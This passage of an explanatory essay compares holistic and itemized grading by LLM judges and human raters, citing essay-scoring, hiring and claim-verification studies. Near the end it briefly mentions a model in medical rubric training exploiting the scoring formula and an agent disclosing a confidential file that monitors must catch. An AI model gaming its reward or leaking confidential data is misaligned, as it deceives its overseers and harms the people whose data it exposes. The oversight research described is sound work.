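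Zhang kept the model and the input the same and made the instructions about equally detailed. The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several interpretations, QAMPARI has questions with a list of correct answers, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite.

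| What the judge does | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the answer into claims | 63.1 | 95.2 | 97.2 |
| Assesses the answer as a whole | 75.6 | 99.4 | 95.6 |
| Splits the reference into claims | 92.5 | 99.6 | 97.1 |
| Splits both | 81.9 | 98.8 | 97.6 |

With a fourth judge model included, judging the whole answer beat judging its parts by 7 to 16 points on ASQA and by 2 to 7 points on QAMPARI. On TruthfulQA, it lost by up to 3 points, a statistically significant difference for two of the four models.

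The faulty answers in ASQA explain most of this. Each contained only half of what the reference contained, and every claim in it could be true. GPT-4.1 recognised 16 percent of these answers as incomplete when it split the answer into claims, 47 percent when it judged holistically, and 87 percent when it split the reference. A judge can check every claim in an answer without noticing that a fact is missing, but splitting the reference gives it that fact to look for. The most accurate method on ASQA was therefore still element-wise.

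That list also has to contain what matters to the user. Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers and accepted nine of the ten incomplete ASQA answers among them as fully supported. One of the nine gave the date when the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but left out its passage, which the reference also covered. By these more lenient labels, splitting the answer did best and splitting the reference did worst, but they differed by only a few answers. Splitting the reference also rejected most of a set of complete answers written by language models, but nobody had checked whether those answers covered everything in the reference.

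### No consistent winner

Two studies of essay scoring and similar tasks give mixed results. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested two models released in 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and measured how similarly each model and a person ranked the same texts. On one set of essays, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more on most itemized scores than on the overall score. On two other sets, it mostly agreed more on the overall score. The first set had the most complicated overall rubric, so splitting it up may have made the task easier.

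The models also judged whether answers followed instructions. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.54 when it gave a single overall score. When it answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each answer in a single request, agreement fell to 0.17 because it answered yes far too often. When it answered each question in a separate request, agreement rose to 0.46. Llama showed the same pattern. A comparison between overall and itemized grading can therefore depend heavily on how the developer presents the questions.

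Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found better agreement with human markers on overall scores. Their best model, also Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.60 on a standard measure of agreement when it gave each essay one score, and 0.41 and 0.32 on two datasets where it scored several traits separately. But the essays, scales and human markers all differed between datasets, so the gap may have little to do with scoring traits separately. Agreement also varied widely by trait. With the same brief style of instructions, it was 0.57 for cohesion, 0.53 for the overall score and 0.20 for grammar.

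The grammar score was low partly because the model marked about a point lower than people did on a five-point scale. A developer can easily correct such a consistent difference by adjusting the model's scores. Kucia and colleagues calculated that, on that dataset, a developer would typically need to compare only five essays with human scores to detect it. If a holistic score is too low, a developer can't tell from that score that grammar is the reason.

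If the number of judgments matters most, developers could simply average the verdicts of many judge models. This works less well if the models make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two cheaper models that choose among fixed answers and write no explanation. The language models repeated 96 percent of one cheaper model's most confident errors and 87 percent of the other's. They would have repeated about half if their errors had been independent.

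In the hiring example, thirteen experts with independent errors raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.42. If half the variance of each expert's errors were common to all of them, even an unlimited number of experts would raise it only to 0.33.

Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions whether the language models read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. Current models may therefore be less likely than GPT-4o to answer badly when given a whole list. In both conditions, though, the judge gave a separate verdict on every criterion, so the study didn't test how a single overall verdict would compare.

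### First impressions, length and wording

A *halo effect* occurs when an overall impression, or one striking quality, affects how a judge sees everything else. Psychologists have documented it in human ratings since 1920. Holistic verdicts are vulnerable to it because a single good or bad feature can decide the outcome. Benton and Gallacher cite a study of spoken English tests in which the candidates' personalities, looks and nationalities influenced judges who compared videos. When a judge only names a winner, nobody can tell afterwards whether such things affected the choice.

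Itemized grading doesn't remove the halo effect if the same judge rates every item, because one overall impression can determine all the ratings. Adding them up then counts the same judgment several times. Kelly and colleagues describe geography examiners who changed their marks for individual parts after seeing the total. Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's overall and itemized scores ranked essays more similarly (0.76 to 0.84) than people's did (0.59 to 0.68), even when the model rated each item in a separate request. They think this is because the model has a consistent idea of what a good essay is, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern, since the model reads the whole essay each time. The human figures are also lower partly because different people gave the overall and itemized scores.

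Judges may reward length for its own sake, but this is hard to establish because longer essays often contain more good material. For overall scores, Kucia and colleagues found that essay length correlated at 0.71 with people's marks and 0.47 with the model's. On one of the itemized datasets, length correlated more strongly with the model's marks (0.33) than with people's (0.18). Zhang added a sentence of filler to each of 50 ASQA answers. This changed 4 to 10 percent of holistic verdicts and 2 to 6 percent of verdicts reached by splitting the answer into parts, a difference of only one or two answers per model.

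Those tests use texts that nobody wrote to get a high score from the judge. Even a small preference for longer texts can matter once training rewards length. Itemized grading is no safer, since training with medical rubrics also produced long answers.

The wording of the instructions also affects both approaches, sometimes in opposite directions. When Kucia and colleagues gave the model the full rubric text instead of a brief prompt, its agreement with people rose from 0.53 to 0.60 for overall scores but fell from 0.32 to 0.24 on the dataset with six traits. They suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another. Testing both approaches with only the full rubric text would therefore understate how well itemized grading can work.

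Itemized grading can also suffer from gaps in the list and a bad rule for adding it up, as it did in rubric training. Research on hiring shows that even a relevant extra item can do harm. Suppose one test correlates with job performance at 0.5, a second at 0.1, and the two tests with each other at 0.5. If an employer gives them equal weight, the total correlates with performance at

(0.5 + 0.1) / √(2 + 2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.35

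which is worse than using the first test alone. The second test adds more noise than information. Meijer and colleagues report that this can happen when one measure is strong, the others are weak and they overlap. But leaving the decision to an expert doesn't solve the problem, because experts who see weak information, such as impressions from an unstructured interview, also tend to give it too much weight.

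### Rating the parts first

Some designs use both approaches and control how much the overall impression can influence the result, most simply by delaying it. In the 1950s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman redesigned the Israeli army's interviews for recruits. Interviewers asked factual questions about six traits and scored each trait before moving to the next. After scoring all six, they closed their eyes, imagined the recruit as a soldier and gave an overall rating. According to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and the final intuitive rating did just as well as the sum.

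The delay limits the halo effect because the interviewer records a score for each trait before forming an overall verdict. The verdict then draws on all six traits rather than just the first impression. Kahneman's result suggests that holistic judgment can be good if it follows a disciplined assessment of the parts.

Many prompts for judge models do the opposite. Zhang's output format asked for the verdict first and the list of claims afterwards, so a model that didn't reason beforehand may have settled on a verdict before listing any claims. This could have weakened all the designs that split a text into claims, but it can't explain why splitting the reference worked so much better than splitting the answer, because the order was the same for both.

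Another option is to add the overall impression to the formula as one more item. Meijer and colleagues illustrate this with five invented candidates for a management job, each rated from 1 to 5 on a cognitive test, conscientiousness, background and an interview. The table shows the sum of the four ratings, the sum with the test and interview counted twice, and the sum after the decision maker adds an overall rating.

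| Candidate | Sum of four ratings | Test and interview counted twice | Overall rating | Sum with overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 22 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 13 | 20.5 | 3.5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 16 | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 2 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17 | 25 | 2.5 | 19.5 |

Candidate 5 comes first under every rule, although the decision maker was not impressed. Candidates 2 and 4 swap places when the weights change or when the overall rating counts. The overall rating is one of five items on the same scale, so it can move the total by at most 4 of the 20 points between the lowest and highest possible scores. That is enough to settle a close case, but not to outweigh the other four items combined.

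Research that Meijer and colleagues cite found that adding an overall rating generally neither improves nor harms accuracy, unless the rating is weighted heavily. But it makes people feel more in control and may make them more willing to use a formula at all. This matters because purely mechanical methods are rare. In one survey that Kuncel and colleagues cite, only 2 percent of people who assess job candidates used them, while almost half combined a formula with their own judgment.

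A riskier design lets the expert see the formula's total and change it. Meijer and colleagues expect this to be less accurate than the formula alone but better than unaided judgment, because the total gives the expert a starting point. Kuncel and colleagues suggest allowing only limited changes and requiring a written reason for each, so that someone can later check whether the changes helped. They also suggest having the formula choose the finalists and letting people choose among them. Most of the finalists are good, so a poor holistic choice does less damage.

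Exam boards could also score each part on a coarser scale. In the levels-only marking that Walland and Benton developed with senior examiners, a marker assigns each essay one of a few levels for content and another for language. The marker no longer has to choose between, say, 13 and 14 points within a level, which examiners find slow and difficult. The time saved is meant to allow more people to mark each essay.

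### Combining two scores from a judge model

*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge that combines an overall score with an itemized one. The judge model compares the criteria in pairs and rates how much more important one is than the other on a scale from 1 to 9. A program converts these ratings into weights for the itemized score.

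The comparisons also provide a test of the judge. If it says that accuracy is twice as important as clarity, and clarity three times as important as style, it should say that accuracy is six times as important as style. The *consistency ratio*, *c*, measures how far the comparisons depart from this and is 0 when they fit together perfectly. The final score is

*S* = *α* × itemized score + (1 − *α*) × overall score, where *α* = *e*^(−7*c*)

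When the comparisons are perfectly consistent, only the itemized score counts. At a ratio of 0.1, the two scores have about equal weight. Above 0.15, the program tries to repair the comparisons and, if that fails, gets new ones from the judge.

The test used 620 pairs of answers in which one was objectively better but the difference was hard to see. The table shows how often each judge model picked the better answer when it scored both on a 10-point scale.

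| Judge model | Overall score alone | Best combined version |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 77.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.8% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.4% | 87.2% |

The combination helped the weakest judge most and did not help the strongest. He and colleagues suggest that a capable model already balances several criteria when it gives an overall score. They recommend the simpler overall score for strong judges on well-defined tasks because the combined method needs many more requests.

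Part of the gain may not come from itemizing. The combined version uses more judgments than a single overall score, and the researchers didn't compare it with an average of several overall scores. Given Benton and Gallacher's result, that comparison would be the most useful one to see. Overall scores on a 10-point scale also often tie, and a second score of any kind can break the tie. In one of the researchers' examples, the overall scores were equal and the itemized scores favoured one answer.

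### Where each approach has won

Adding up separate ratings has done best when each rating carries some evidence about the outcome and a higher rating always points toward the same outcome. Even crude weights then work well. For example, doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone. Adding up ratings also works better when there is a complete list of what the object should contain, as with the reference texts in ASQA, or when the judge is too weak to keep track of several criteria at once.

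Judging the whole has worked better than adding up the parts when the list of parts left out the fault. For example, judges who checked only the claims in an incomplete answer missed what it omitted. In medical rubric training, where the model could learn to exploit the scoring formula, holistic judgment also led to less damage than simply adding up the scores, but didn't prevent it entirely.

To catch a fault that depends on a combination, such as an agent's disclosure of a confidential file, a judge must see all the relevant parts. The hiring and essay studies don't test this directly, because the separate ratings in them were informative on their own. A judge that sees everything can still judge badly, as happened with the monitors that read complete physics solutions.

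Experience won't necessarily make an overseer better at this. Meijer and colleagues cite the view that people develop reliable intuition only where outcomes are fairly predictable and they learn whether they were right. Recruiters rarely get such feedback, and people who review AI transcripts may get even less, because a harmful transcript that passes review may never be discovered. An overseer can create some feedback by planting known faults in some of the transcripts. If reviewers rate the parts before giving an overall verdict, and the overseer records both, the records would show which kind of judgment catches which faults and how much weight to give each.
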